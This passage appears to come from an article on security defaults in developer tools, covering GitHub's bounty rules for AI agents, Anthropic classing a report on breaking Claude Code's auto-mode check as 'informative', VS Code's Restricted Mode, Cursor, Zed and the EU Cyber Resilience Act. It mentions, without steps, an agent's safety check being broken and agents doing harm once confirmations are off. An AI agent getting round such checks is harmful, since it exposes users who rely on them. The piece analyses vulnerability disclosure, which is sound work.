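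GitHub's bounty rules have another weakness, because they depend on whether the agent skipped a confirmation. If the user has turned off confirmation prompts, the agent has none to skip, however much harm it does. Users who turn off the prompts probably don't realise that many possible vulnerabilities then count as their own decisions.

Anthropic has taken a similar position on auto mode, its automated check for Claude Code. According to paddo, the company classed Johann Rehberger's August 2026 report about breaking auto mode as "informative", on the grounds that the mode is a convenience feature, not a security boundary. This is consistent, since Anthropic has never claimed that the check is perfect. But earlier that month it had made auto mode the default, after publishing evidence that the check stopped far more dangerous commands than people did, so users could reasonably conclude that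 the check was there to protect them.

### Should makers act when most people click yes?

When commenters explained that they often open a folder under time pressure, just to read a log or make a quick edit, Imms thanked them and passed the discussion on. He also filed requests to revise the prompt's wording and to stop VS Code from showing it for system and temporary folders, which he thought should probably open in Restricted Mode.

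The VS Code team then went further than Imms had expected. It turned off automatic tasks by default, and later made VS Code open every new folder in Restricted Mode. Neither change protects someone who then trusts a hostile project, so Imms's argument still holds. The team improved the defaults without conceding that the old ones were vulnerabilities. That seems a sensible way to handle a default that works as designed but often surprises people.

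Once a company knows that people accept nearly all of its prompts, it can't treat each acceptance as a considered decision, though no maker can protect users from every careless click. How much the company should change depends on how much users would lose. Few people need a project to start programs when they open it, so they would lose little if that were turned off. They would lose a lot if an AI editor turned off its AI, as Cursor says. But Cursor could presumably block automatic tasks and leave its AI features on, because VS Code, which it is based on, now controls the two separately.

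A strict default can still leave the decision to the user. Zed also starts projects in Restricted Mode, and its *Worktree trust* says the aim is to let users choose according to "their own threat model and risk tolerance". Language servers and MCP servers that the user installed for all projects still start as usual.

### What European law requires

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires makers of most commercial software to supply it with a "secure by default configuration". Once a maker releases a security update, it must also publish a description of the vulnerability, its severity and the products it affects, although it may delay this in justified cases to give users time to update. Under the Act as adopted, these rules apply from 11 December 2027. A separate duty to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting began on 11 September 2026.

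The Act doesn't settle whether a trust prompt is enough to make a default secure. Its disclosure rule is clearer and would make silent fixes like Cursor's harder to justify. However, the rule applies only to vulnerabilities, so a company that had labelled a report "informative" could argue that it had nothing to disclose.
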